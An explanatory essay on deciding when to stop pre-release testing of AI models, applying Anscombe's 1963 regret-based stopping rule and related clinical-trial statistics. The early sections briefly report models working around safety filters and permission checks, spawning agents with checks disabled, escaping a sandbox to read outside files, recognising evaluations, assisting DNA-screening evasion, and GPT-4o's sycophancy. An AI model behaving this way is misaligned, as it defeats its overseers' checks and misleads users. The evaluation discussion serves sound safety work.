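# When to stop testing an AI model and release it: Anscombe's stopping rule and its limits

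## The decision to stop testing, and where the rule comes from

Before a company releases a new AI model, the candidate model, it tests it, and someone has to decide when to stop. The evidence at that point is usually good but not overwhelming. Another week of tests might turn up a fault, but it would also keep everyone outside the test on the current model for another week. Doctors running clinical trials face much the same choice. In 1963 the statistician F. J. Anscombe proposed a rule that treats the patients in the trial and those who come later as one population, and stops the trial when further testing would probably do that population more harm than good.

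In one recent release, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, access to its model GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates the preliminary findings to October 30, the final report to November 13 and the public release to November 17. One test measured whether the model would help someone get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first version refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. With the filters on, the model refused every request throughout. Four days of testing were enough to find this fault, but nobody knows whether another three weeks would have found others.

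### What the testing consists of

Much of the testing is automated. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and evaluators run the model on each task several times because it can pass once and fail the next time. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some current evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. The institute's software ends an evaluation once the score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In the institute's trials, this eliminated between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs. The software determines when to stop measuring a score, which is a narrower question than whether to release the model.

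Other tests need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do harm. SecureBio's virologists, for instance, ask it high-risk questions by hand. Companies also give early access to their own staff and selected outsiders, and monitor how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions monitored this way, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks disabled. An outside partner also saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

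Government institutes also run their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily humans can monitor its reasoning. AISI also keeps "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in the hardest range, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), published two weeks after the model's release. But an institute can test a model before release only if the developer chooses to share it. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes the first time that AISI had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

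Test results are usually mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, from OpenAI's own summary, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was in a test.

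A developer can also delay a release or limit who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners instead. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September release because it had triggered safety protocols.

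### Costs, errors and the terms for them

Testing can harm two groups of people. Test participants are exposed to the candidate model, or to its errors, before anyone knows how good it is. Waiting users stay on the current model, and lose out if the candidate is better. When testing ends, the developer may also make the wrong decision, either releasing a candidate that is worse than the current model or holding back one that is better.

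To compare these losses, we need to know how many people, or how many uses, are at stake. This number, which includes the people in the trial, is the horizon, *N*. Colton's *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments* gives the example of patients with a particular type of cancer in a particular period. The horizon is finite because a new drug will eventually arrive and reopen the question. For an AI model, the horizon might be the number of conversations between now and the arrival of the next model.

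Regret is the benefit lost because someone received the worse of two options. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and one treatment cures ten more patients per hundred than the other. A trial that puts 100 patients on each treatment loses ten cures among those given the worse one. Choosing the wrong treatment for the remaining 800 would lose another 80. If the trial leaves a 5 percent chance of choosing wrongly, the expected regret is 10 + 0.05 × 80 = 14 cures. A bigger trial raises the first term and lowers the second.

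The chance of choosing wrongly depends on the evidence. Suppose raters compare the two models' answers on 400 tasks, without knowing which model wrote which, and prefer the candidate's answer on 220 of them, or 55 percent.

- The standard error is the typical amount by which such a figure would vary if the raters repeated the exercise with fresh tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the candidate is two standard errors above an even split.
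- The one-sided p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the candidate if the two models were really equal. Here it is between 2 and 3 percent.
- A prior is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the test. Going by past upgrades, the team might have expected a true preference rate of around 50 percent, give or take 5 points (one standard deviation).
- The posterior is the same distribution once the data are in. The data are twice as precise as the prior and so get four times the weight, which gives (50 + 4 × 55) / 5 = 54 percent, give or take 2.2 points. That leaves a probability of just under 4 percent that the candidate is the worse model.
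- A stopping rule says when the test ends. "Stop after 400 comparisons" is one. "Stop as soon as either model is 40 preferences ahead" is another.

Either of those stopping rules could have produced these data, since 220 against 180 is a lead of 40. Which one the team was following affects the p-value but not the posterior. Under the second rule the team was checking after every comparison, and if the two models were equal, the candidate would lead by 40 at some point in the first 400 comparisons between 4 and 5 percent of the time, nearly double the earlier figure. Statisticians were already arguing in the 1950s about whether the stopping rule should matter, and Anscombe's rule came out of that argument.

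### Armitage, Anscombe and the patients outside the trial

Peter Armitage came to the subject through wartime work on sampling inspection of munitions, as he recalled in an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013). An inspector might take 30 fuses from a large batch and count the duds. It was more efficient to start with a small sample, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and take more fuses only if it was not. Abraham Wald turned this idea into a general theory. *Anscombe’s Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) explains that, given fixed limits on both kinds of error, Wald's test decides between two exact hypotheses with the smallest average number of observations.

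Armitage joined the Medical Research Council's statistical unit in 1947 and took the idea into medicine, where the reason for stopping early was ethical rather than economic. His 1960 book *Sequential Medical Trials* set out plans that controlled both the chance of announcing a difference between treatments that are equal and the chance of missing a real one. The first error was the pressing worry, because a doctor who tests the data again and again, and stops at the first significant result, is likely to announce a breakthrough that is only luck.

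Armitage, like Anscombe, cared about patients. His plans were meant to detect large effects quickly so that fewer people got the inferior treatment. They also protected readers of the published result, who had no other way of knowing how often the investigators had looked at the data. He made this second point most bluntly in a 1959 discussion, transcribed online as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021). Armitage granted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, and counted this against them. He said that if someone deliberately stopped when the data had strayed far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

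L. J. Savage, the leading Bayesian in the room, answered with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn (and put back) triples the odds in favor of "mostly red", and each black ball divides them by three. An experimenter who wants to "prove" mostly red at odds of at least ten to one has to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance of ever getting there, even with unlimited draws, is 1 in 27. In general, an experimenter has at most a one in ten chance of pushing the odds tenfold toward a false hypothesis, whatever stopping rule they use.

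This is a good answer, but it has a weakness that Savage partly conceded. When the true value can lie anywhere on a scale, the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. If one treatment is very slightly worse, an experimenter who keeps testing long enough can almost certainly make it look better. Savage replied that a spread-out prior already gives so small a difference a low probability. David Cox objected that this partly prejudges the issue. I don't think his objection defeats the Bayesian approach, but many AI upgrades may differ only slightly from the current model, so the prior needs to be chosen carefully.

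In a 1963 review of the book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Anscombe wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax" and that the experimenter "should feel entirely uninhibited ...". On this view, error rates describe results that could have occurred but did not, so they are no guide to what the actual data mean. Anscombe thought the length of a trial should depend on its effect on all *N* patients, inside and outside the trial, and looked for the stopping rule that minimized expected regret across all of them.

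The idea was in the air. Theodore Colton had read a paper with a very similar model in Paris in September 1961, and it came out in the same volume, directly after Anscombe's review and a reply from Armitage. Colton's complaint about error rates was more practical: doctors find it hard to name the difference they want to detect and the probability with which they want to detect it, so the numbers end up arbitrary. He put a single cost in their place. With *n* patients on each treatment and a true difference of δ between the treatments,

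$$\text{expected regret} = \delta\,[\,n + (N-2n)\times P(\text{wrong choice})\,].$$

Colton showed that a trial of fixed size should never include more than a third of the horizon. The best share shrinks as the horizon grows, and is 8.6 percent in one of the cases he tabulated. He credited earlier work by R. Maurice outside medicine. In *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, Chernoff and Petkau (1979) write that Maurice's 1959 paper used the same model as Anscombe's, but without the prior and for industrial production.

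In his reply, Armitage doubted that science would gain from researchers putting numbers on their vague prior beliefs. He also thought that trials as large as Anscombe's theory called for were beyond the resources of the time, and that once a difference had reached three or four standard errors, "the pressure to stop the trial would be overwhelming". Although Anscombe's rule is built on concern for patients, with a long horizon it often stops a trial later than convention does, because the many people still to be treated have a large stake in the answer being right. The rule ends the trial when the one-sided p-value has fallen to half the share of the horizon used. After 200 patients out of 100,000, the threshold is therefore 0.1 percent, and a difference of three standard errors, with a p-value of 0.135 percent, does not quite meet it.

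The objection about resources is weaker for AI, at least for automated tests, which a developer can run by the thousand. Developers do face pressure to stop, though it is as likely to come from a launch date as from an ethical concern like a doctor's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company wanted to release "both safely and quickly" and so set its filters conservatively, even though this blocks some harmless requests. The argument over error rates also continues. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), an essay from Armitage's side of the dispute, says the "P-value accumulates" over repeated looks. An outsider judging a developer's published results is in much the same position as Armitage's reader, and has good reason to ask how often the developer looked. The developer, who has to choose a release date and deal with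 the consequences, is closer to Anscombe's position.

In 2013, Armitage still doubted that horizon models were useful in practice, particularly after years on the committees that monitor trials as they run. One of those trials was Concorde, an Anglo-French study of the drug zidovudine in people with HIV. An American trial with a similar protocol had stopped early because fewer of the treated patients were getting worse. Concorde's own data pointed the same way, but the committee continued the trial because the benefit might fade with longer follow-up. Later analyses supported that concern. The American trial needed longer follow-up, and more patients would not have helped much. A week of tests on an AI model can likewise be too short to reveal a fault that only appears after months of use.

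## Anscombe's rule: derivation, calculation and performance

Anscombe's model has two treatments, A and B, and a horizon of *N* patients. During the trial, doctors treat patients in pairs and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets A. After *n* pairs they stop, and the other *N* − 2*n* patients get the treatment that is ahead. The problem is to choose when to stop, and that choice can depend on every result so far. For an AI release, the treatments would be the candidate model and the current model, and a pair might be two similar requests, one sent to each model.

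Each pair gives one number, the outcome for the patient on A minus the outcome for the patient on B. These differences follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an unknown average δ and a known standard deviation σ. If δ is positive, A is better. The model leaves out money and also assumes that each result arrives before the next pair begins, that nobody outside the trial gets either treatment while it runs, and that doctors never reopen the trial once they have chosen a treatment.

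### Expected regret

For a given δ, the expected regret is the sum that Colton used:

$$n|\delta| + (N-2n)\,|\delta|\times P(\text{wrong choice}).$$

Since nobody knows δ, the doctors have to average over what they believe about it.

Suppose their prior for δ is normal, centered on zero, with standard deviation σ₀. A prior like this carries as much weight as *n*₀ = σ²/σ₀² earlier pairs that showed no difference on average. After *n* real pairs, the posterior is also normal. Its mean *m* and standard deviation *s* are

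$$m = \frac{\text{sum of the differences}}{n_0+n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_0+n}}.$$

The strength of the evidence is *z* = |*m*|/*s*, the number of standard deviations between the estimate and zero. The probability that the leading treatment is actually worse is 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With a flat prior (*n*₀ = 0), this probability equals the one-sided p-value.

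Chernoff and Petkau work out the expected regret of stopping at this point, known as the posterior risk. Write φ for the standard normal density and let ψ(*z*) = φ(*z*) + *z*(Φ(*z*) − ½). The average size of δ, ignoring its sign, is then 2*s*ψ(*z*), and the average loss per later patient from a possible wrong choice is *s*ψ(*z*) − |*m*|/2. Multiplying these by *n* and *N* − 2*n* and adding them gives

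$$\text{posterior risk} = N s\,\psi(z) - \left(\frac{N}{2}-n\right)|m|.$$

If the treatments are exactly level, the formula gives *N*/2 times the average size of δ, which is what the doctors would expect to lose by tossing a coin. If one treatment has an overwhelming lead, the formula gives *n*|*m*|, because only the trial patients on the worse treatment have lost anything.

### Where Anscombe's threshold comes from

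Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, describes Anscombe's argument for his threshold as heuristic and notes that Anscombe did not compute the exact solution. The posterior risk shows why the threshold is reasonable.

Let *q* be the probability that the leading treatment is the worse one. If the leader really is better, *n* patients have had the worse treatment, all of them in the trial. If the leader is worse, *N* − *n* patients will end up with it, *n* in the trial and *N* − 2*n* afterwards. Now suppose the results had been slightly more favorable to the leader, so that the whole posterior moved by a small amount ε. With probability 1 − *q*, this adds *n*ε to the regret, because the trial patients on the other treatment have missed out on a little more. With probability *q*, it takes away (*N* − *n*)ε, because the mistake would be a little less serious. The two effects cancel when

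$$n(1-q) = (N-n)\,q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q = \frac{n}{N}.$$

For a trial of *n* pairs, this is the result at which stopping has the lowest posterior risk. With a smaller lead, most of the expected regret comes from the risk of choosing the wrong treatment for everyone else. With a larger lead, most of it is for patients already treated, whom further testing cannot help. Anscombe's rule is to stop as soon as *q* falls to *n*/*N*. Since 2*n* patients have taken part, the share of the horizon used is *r* = 2*n*/*N*, so the threshold is *r*/2.

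The argument is incomplete because it compares different results after the same number of pairs, whereas the doctors must decide whether to stop now or carry on. To choose, they would need to know the value of carrying on, which depends on when they would stop later.

### Working backwards from the horizon

We can get around this by starting at the end, when no patients are left and there is nothing to decide, and working back one pair at a time. Suppose there are 20 patients, few enough to do the calculation by hand. One treatment is better, and before the trial it is equally likely to be A or B. The better treatment has a 3 in 4 chance of winning each pair, and each patient who gets the worse one adds 1 to the regret. As with Savage's urn, each win triples the odds in favor of the winner, so a lead of one leaves a 1 in 4 chance that the leader is worse, and a lead of two leaves a 1 in 10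 chance.

- After nine pairs, with one treatment ahead by one, stopping costs 9 for the trial plus 2 × ¼ for the last two patients, or 9.5. A tenth pair would bring the total to 10. The doctors should stop.
- After eight pairs, with the treatments level, stopping costs 8 + 4 × ½ = 10. Another pair is sure to produce a lead of one after nine pairs, which costs 9.5. They should carry on.
- After seven pairs, with a lead of one, stopping costs 8.5. If they carry on, the leader wins the next pair with probability 0.625, which gives 8.4, and otherwise the scores are level again, which gives 9.5. The average is 8.81, so they should stop.
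- After five pairs, with a lead of one, stopping costs 7.5 and carrying on costs 7.44 on average. They should carry on, though only just.

Working backward to the first pair gives the whole rule. For the first six pairs the doctors need a lead of two to stop, and from the seventh pair a lead of one is enough. The expected regret is 4.51. Anscombe's rule differs only after five pairs, when a lead of one is already enough because ¼ = 5/20. Its expected regret is 4.52. The best trial of a fixed size has three pairs and an expected regret of 5.19, and choosing without a trial has an expected regret of 10.

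With normal outcomes the evidence can take any value, so the calculation needs a computer, but the steps are the same. Chernoff and Petkau put the possible states of the trial on a fine grid and let the estimate move up or down one small step at a time, with probability ½ each way. The value of carrying on is then the average of two neighboring values. Jobjörnsson and Christensen instead write an equation for the stopping boundary and solve it point by point, again starting from the horizon.

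One boundary serves for every horizon, every σ and every normal prior. This works because the evidence is in standard deviations and the trial's progress is a share of all the information that the patients could ever provide:

$$t = \frac{n_0+n}{n_0+N/2}.$$

With a flat prior, *t* equals *r*. A prior equivalent to *n*₀ pairs starts the trial partway along the boundary and pulls the estimate toward zero.

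The table shows Chernoff and Petkau's optimal boundary beside Anscombe's, for a flat prior. The doctors stop when the lead reaches the number of standard errors shown, or equivalently when the one-sided p-value falls to the nominal level beside it.

| Share of horizon used | Optimal lead | Optimal level | Anscombe's lead | Anscombe's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.71 | 0.0103% | 3.89 | 0.005% |
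| 0.1% | 3.08 | 0.105% | 3.29 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 7.5% | 1.64 | 5% |
| 20% | 1.14 | 12.8% | 1.28 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 24.7% | 0.67 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.37 | 35.6% | 0.25 | 40% |

Early in the trial, the optimal level almost equals the share of the horizon used, so a trial that has used 1 percent of its horizon should stop at a p-value of about 1 percent. Anscombe's level is half that share. The two rules cross a little before the halfway point, after which Anscombe's rule stops sooner. The conventional hurdle of 1.96 standard errors matches Anscombe's rule when the trial has used 5 percent of the horizon, and matches the optimal rule at a little under 3 percent. In this model, the conventional hurdle is too lenient before that point and too strict after it.

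The boundary assumes that doctors can stop at any instant, but results come in one pair at a time. Chernoff and Petkau correct for this by lowering the required lead slightly. With a flat prior, the reduction after *n* pairs is about 0.58/√*n* standard errors, which is 0.06 after 100 pairs and less than 0.01 after 5,000. The approximation holds up even in small trials. In one case with a horizon of 100 patients, waiting for whole pairs raised the expected regret by just under 4 percent.

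### A million patients

Suppose a million patients will need treatment before something better comes along, and 10,000 of them have taken part in the trial so far, in 5,000 pairs. The outcome is a symptom score with a standard deviation of 10 points between patients. The difference within a pair has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14.1 points, so the average difference over 5,000 pairs has a standard error of 14.1/√5,000 = 0.2 points. The doctors have a flat prior.

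The trial has used 1 percent of the horizon. Anscombe's rule stops it at a p-value of 0.005, which means a lead of 2.58 standard errors (0.52 points). The optimal rule stops it at a p-value of about 0.01, or a lead of 2.33 standard errors (0.47 points). At Anscombe's threshold, the two quantities in his argument balance exactly, since 5,000 × 0.995 and 995,000 × 0.005 both equal 4,975 patients.

At a lead of 0.49 points, the optimal rule stops the trial and Anscombe's rule continues it. The choice between them matters little. The posterior gives a 0.7 percent chance that the leader is the worse treatment, and if it is, the difference is probably tiny. Averaged over the posterior, the loss to the remaining 990,000 patients from a possible wrong choice is about 460 points. Each further pair adds an expected loss of about 0.49 points, because one of the two patients gets the treatment that is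 probably worse. Even if more testing could identify the better treatment with certainty, the expected gain would offset the loss from only about 945 more pairs, in a trial that has already run for 5,000.

A prior changes the figures moderately. If the doctors' prior is worth 1,000 pairs, *t* rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, which lowers the optimal threshold to about 2.26. But the prior also shrinks the observed lead, so the trial results alone have to show a lead of about 2.48 standard errors.

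Anyone who takes these formulas from the literature has to check how *n* is defined. In Anscombe's *n*/*N*, *n* is the number of pairs. Jobjörnsson and Christensen use *n* for the number of patients, so their *n*/*N* is twice as large for the same trial. Someone who enters 10,000 patients into Anscombe's formula instead of 5,000 pairs gets a threshold of 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The mistake does no harm here because 1 percent happens to be the threshold under the optimal rule.

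Using the wrong σ causes a more serious error. Chernoff and Petkau use the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, while Colton uses that of a single patient's outcome, which is smaller by a factor of √2. If the doctors used 10 points when the correct value was 14.1, a lead of 0.36 points would appear to be 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.82. They would calculate their chance of being wrong when they stopped as 0.5 percent, when it was actually 3.4 percent.

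### Trials of a fixed size

Sometimes nobody can check the results as they come in, and the size of the trial has to be set beforehand. Colton worked out the best size under the same regret. Let *p* be the share of the horizon that goes on each treatment during the trial, so that the whole trial takes 2*p*, and let

$$R = \frac{N\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of one patient's outcome. *R* compares what the whole horizon could reveal about δ with what the doctors already know. It is large when there are many patients or when the treatments may well be far apart, and small when outcomes are noisy.

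Perfect knowledge from the start would bring the largest possible gain over choosing at random. A trial secures this share of it, on average:

$$(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{Rp}{1+Rp}}.$$

The first factor is the share of patients left to benefit from the result, and the second measures how well the result tracks the truth. A larger *p* lowers the first and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4*Rp*² + 6*p* − 1 = 0, so the best choice is

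$$p^* = \frac{1}{3+\sqrt{9+4R}}.$$

When *R* is close to zero, *p*\* is one sixth, so the whole trial reaches its limit of a third of all patients. As *R* grows, *p*\* falls, to 10 percent for each treatment at *R* = 10 and 4.3 percent at *R* = 100. The one-third limit does not depend on the prior, because enlarging a fixed trial beyond it lowers the expected gain whatever the true difference is. Colton also found that doctors who always put a sixth of the patients on each treatment get at least two thirds of the gain from the best trial size, so even a poor guess at *R* leaves most of the benefit.

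In the symptom score example, suppose the doctors expect differences of around one point (σ₀ = 1). Then *R* is 5,000, and the best fixed trial puts about 6,900 patients on each treatment. The two groups together are 1.4 percent of the horizon.

The same formula appeared in marketing more than fifty years later. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) studies companies that try two versions of an email or web page on some customers and then give the winner to everyone else. Its formula for the best test size looks different from Colton's but reduces to it, with *R* = *N*σ²/*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of one customer's response and σ is how much the true averages vary between versions.

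The company picks the version that did better in the test, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Feit and Berman argue that significance tests guard against the wrong mistake, which is declaring a winner when two versions perform equally well. That mistake does no harm, because customers do just as well with either version. This assumes that switching versions causes no expense or disruption, which is easier to accept for a subject line than for an AI model that other companies have built products around.

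One of their illustrations is an email tool that sends each of two subject lines to 8,910 people from a list of 59,404, then sends the one that did better to the rest. Each test group is 15 percent of the list, close to the formula's maximum of a sixth. A test this large is right only if the company expects almost no difference between subject lines. If about 20 percent of people open such emails, the formula gives this size only when the true opening rates vary by about 0.17 percentage points from one subject line to another.

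If they vary by two points instead, the best test sends each version to about 2,160 people. A conventional test, designed to detect a one-point difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, needs about 25,100 people per version, or 85 percent of the list in total. The smaller test picks the worse subject line about 13 percent of the time, mostly when the two differ little. Its expected regret is about 99 missed openings, roughly half of them during the test. The larger test has an expected regret of about 568, because so few people are left to benefit from the result.

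Anscombe's rule often runs longer than a conventional sequential trial, but it can stop sooner than a conventional fixed trial when the population is small. The sequential trial can stop at two standard errors after using very little of the horizon, when Anscombe's rule would continue testing. The fixed trial is sized to detect a chosen difference, regardless of how many people will use the answer, so it can use up most of a small population.

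### Sequential rules against fixed ones

A fixed trial has to be large enough for small differences, and it stays that large even when the difference turns out to be big. In the symptom-score example, the fixed trial always gives the worse treatment to about 6,900 people. A sequential trial's typical length can be estimated by finding when a lead equal to the true difference would cross the optimal boundary. This happens after about 100 pairs if one treatment is better by five points, about 1,500 pairs if it is better by one point, and about 4,500 pairs if it is better by half a point.

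This advantage grows with the horizon *N*. Chernoff and Petkau found that the expected regret of the optimal rule grows in proportion to (log *N*)². For the best fixed trial it grows in proportion to √*N*, and if doctors split patients evenly throughout, it grows in proportion to *N*. When the horizon goes from ten thousand patients to a million, expected regret rises by factors of 2.25, 10 and 100 respectively.

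The squared logarithm comes from two effects of a longer horizon. Establishing a difference of δ takes about (*z*σ/δ)² pairs, where σ is again the standard deviation within a pair. Each pair adds |δ| to the regret, so the total is about *z*²σ²/|δ|. A longer horizon requires stronger evidence, and *z*² grows roughly as log *N*. A longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to settle smaller differences, so averaging 1/|δ| over the differences the prior allows brings in the second logarithm.

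Colton tested a simple sequential plan that stops when one treatment's total lead reaches a fixed amount. The best fixed trial had only about 5 percent more regret than this plan at *R* = 0.37, but about two thirds more at *R* = 58.5. Colton's own comparison appears to show the opposite because it measures the gain over choosing at random. By that measure, the sequential plan gained 25.3 percent more than the fixed trial when *R* was close to zero, but only 11.5 percent more at *R* = 58.5. The difference in gain shrinks because both methods capture most of the available gain when the horizon is long. At *R* = 58.5 the sequential plan gets 87 percent of it and the fixed trial 78 percent, which leaves shortfalls of 13 and 22 percent.

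Feit and Berman still argue for the fixed test. They compare it with Thompson sampling, which keeps testing and gradually sends more people to whichever version looks better. The fixed test had nearly the same regret under a wide range of conditions, is easier to run, and has a clear decision point. They also show that its expected regret is never more than 3*s*√*N*/√π, however far apart the versions are likely to be, and they give both methods a regret of order √*N*. This order is an upper limit on growth, so it does not contradict the much slower growth that Chernoff and Petkau found for the best sequential rule. For a list of 60,000 email addresses, the simpler method may well be worth the extra regret. A widely used AI model could have a horizon thousands of times longer, and the gap between √*N* and (log *N*)² would then matter much more.

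### How much the exact threshold matters

Anscombe's rule does nearly as well as the optimal one. Its efficiency, which is the optimal rule's expected regret divided by its own, was 94 to 100 percent over the range of priors and horizons that Chernoff and Petkau tabulated, so at worst it had about 6 percent more regret. They credit David Siegmund with discovering this first. The trial itself accounts for a slightly larger share of the regret under Anscombe's rule than under the optimal one, as one would expect from a rule that usually stops later.

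Lai writes that Anscombe's rule turned out not to be a good approximation to the optimal one, which sounds like a disagreement. But he is talking about the thresholds, which differ by a factor of two early on, and he agrees that the results are similar. His evidence includes simulations that he, Bruce Levin, Herbert Robbins and Siegmund published in 1980. They set a demanding standard for comparison: a fixed trial designed by someone who already knows the size of the difference and lacks only its direction. Write *x* = |δ|√*n*/σ for the number of standard errors that the true difference would amount to after *n* pairs. The best size for such a trial satisfies

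$$\frac{N}{n} = 2\left[1+\frac{2\Phi(x)-1}{x\,\varphi(x)}\right].$$

When δ is close to zero, the right-hand side is 6, which again gives Colton's limit of one sixth for each treatment. The four statisticians turned the formula into a sequential rule by replacing the unknown δ with its current estimate and stopping once the trial reached the size given by the formula. This rule, Anscombe's rule and the optimal rule all performed about as well as the fixed trial designed using the true δ, even when the horizon was only 100 patients.

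The new rule is much stricter than the other two at the start. After 10,000 of a million patients, it requires a lead of 3.10 standard errors to stop, compared with 2.58 for Anscombe's rule and 2.33 for the optimal one. The corresponding p-values range from 0.1 percent for the new rule to 1 percent for the optimal one.

Stopping too early can do more harm than stopping too late. Colin Begg and Cyrus Mehta proposed stopping as soon as no further block of testing, of any fixed size, would be worthwhile. Their rule undervalues further testing because it ignores the option of stopping partway through a block if the answer becomes clear. After 10,000 of a million patients, it stops at a lead of only about 1.4 standard errors, with an 8 percent chance that the leader is the worse treatment. Chernoff and Petkau found the rule quite inefficient, though still far better than never choosing. A trial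 that runs somewhat too long gives a few more patients the worse treatment, while one that stops much too early can give it to everyone who comes later. Doctors who are unsure of the exact threshold should therefore choose the stricter one, as long as nobody outside the trial is waiting for the result.

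## Setting up the comparison when most users are waiting

Before an AI release, nearly all users are waiting. A few thousand people may have early access to the candidate model while millions keep using the current one. Anscombe's model doesn't count what users lose by waiting, because it assumes that patients outside the trial get neither treatment until it ends. That assumption suits the email tests that Feit and Berman studied, since people lose little if a marketing email arrives a few hours later, but it doesn't suit a product that people use every day.

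Most of Anscombe's medical trial setup is simple to apply to AI models, with the candidate model as treatment A and the current model as treatment B. Deciding what should count as a patient and what to measure is harder.

### A week of use

Each of Anscombe's patients gets one treatment and has one outcome, but a user comes back, sometimes many times a day. One person's use over one week is therefore a better unit than a conversation or a person. Ten conversations with one person provide less evidence than ten conversations with ten people, so a team that treats conversations as independent will overstate its evidence. Counting people doesn't work because the same person may spend five weeks on the current model and the next twenty on the candidate. If the unit is one person's use over one week, the horizon is the number of users multiplied by the number of weeks, and every week that passes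 uses up the same share of it.

A week also gives people some time to find out that an answer was bad. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and A/B tests. Only the A/B tests involved ordinary users, and they measured engagement time and thumbs up or down. OpenAI later said that the automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its forum. A user can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up immediately and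 be harmed days later by acting on it. A week will catch some of these cases, but not all.

Results from the same person in different weeks are not fully independent. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from lasting differences between people, four weeks with the same testers provide only as much information as 1.6 weeks with new testers each week. Bringing in new testers gives more information about the average user but reduces the chance of seeing slow effects.

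### One scale for benefit and harm

The rule adds up losses across people, so the outcome has to be a quantity that can be added, with harms as negative amounts. Health economists already have one, which Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) use in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*. They start from the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the patient's health during it. They multiply the number of these years by what the health service will pay for one, typically £20,000 to £30,000 in the UK, and subtract the cost of treatment. This gives a single figure even for a drug that prolongs life but is expensive and has unpleasant side effects.

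The choice of scale can change the length of a trial considerably. Flight and colleagues reran three British trials in simulation, with a stopping rule that maximized this net benefit minus the cost of the research. The rule increased the average size of one trial by 75 percent and its net benefit by 6.7 percent. It reduced the average size of another by 42 percent and increased its net benefit by only 0.27 percent. The original designs had therefore performed reasonably well.

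For a general-purpose AI model, time is a reasonable unit for measuring outcomes. The outcome could be the minutes the model saves someone in a week, minus the minutes they or anyone else lose to its errors, with money converted to minutes at a fixed rate. People will disagree about some of the conversions, but a team that uses a benchmark score instead usually ends up counting all successes as equal and all failures as equal, which is hard to defend.

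Suppose a candidate completes seven more tasks in every hundred than the current model, and each saves the user half an hour, for a total gain of 210 minutes. If it also destroys a day's work (480 minutes) in one more task per hundred, users are 270 minutes worse off overall, even though the score has risen by seven points. A score can also understate an improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores don't reflect the time per task, which was about 40 minutes for the newer model and 75 for the older one.

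Running a benchmark repeatedly reduces the uncertainty about how the models do on those tasks, but not about whether a higher score means more benefit for users. A developer can run it so many times that the standard error almost disappears, and any stopping rule would then end the test within a day, even if the uncertainty about the benefit to users were still two minutes a week.

### Users outside the test

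Most AI tests have no human subject. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly with automated attackers, for example, and a bad answer to a program harms nobody. The computing still costs money. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, with every question asked five times, need a million calls to the model, and notes that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. If a model has millions of users, though, they probably lose more from the delay than the developer spends on computing.

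Some medical trials come close to this situation. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* contrasts trials for coronary artery disease, where the vast majority of the people affected by the result are outside the trial, with trials for a rare childhood cancer, where many of them may be in it. An AI release is like the heart disease trial, but with an even larger share of the affected people outside the test.

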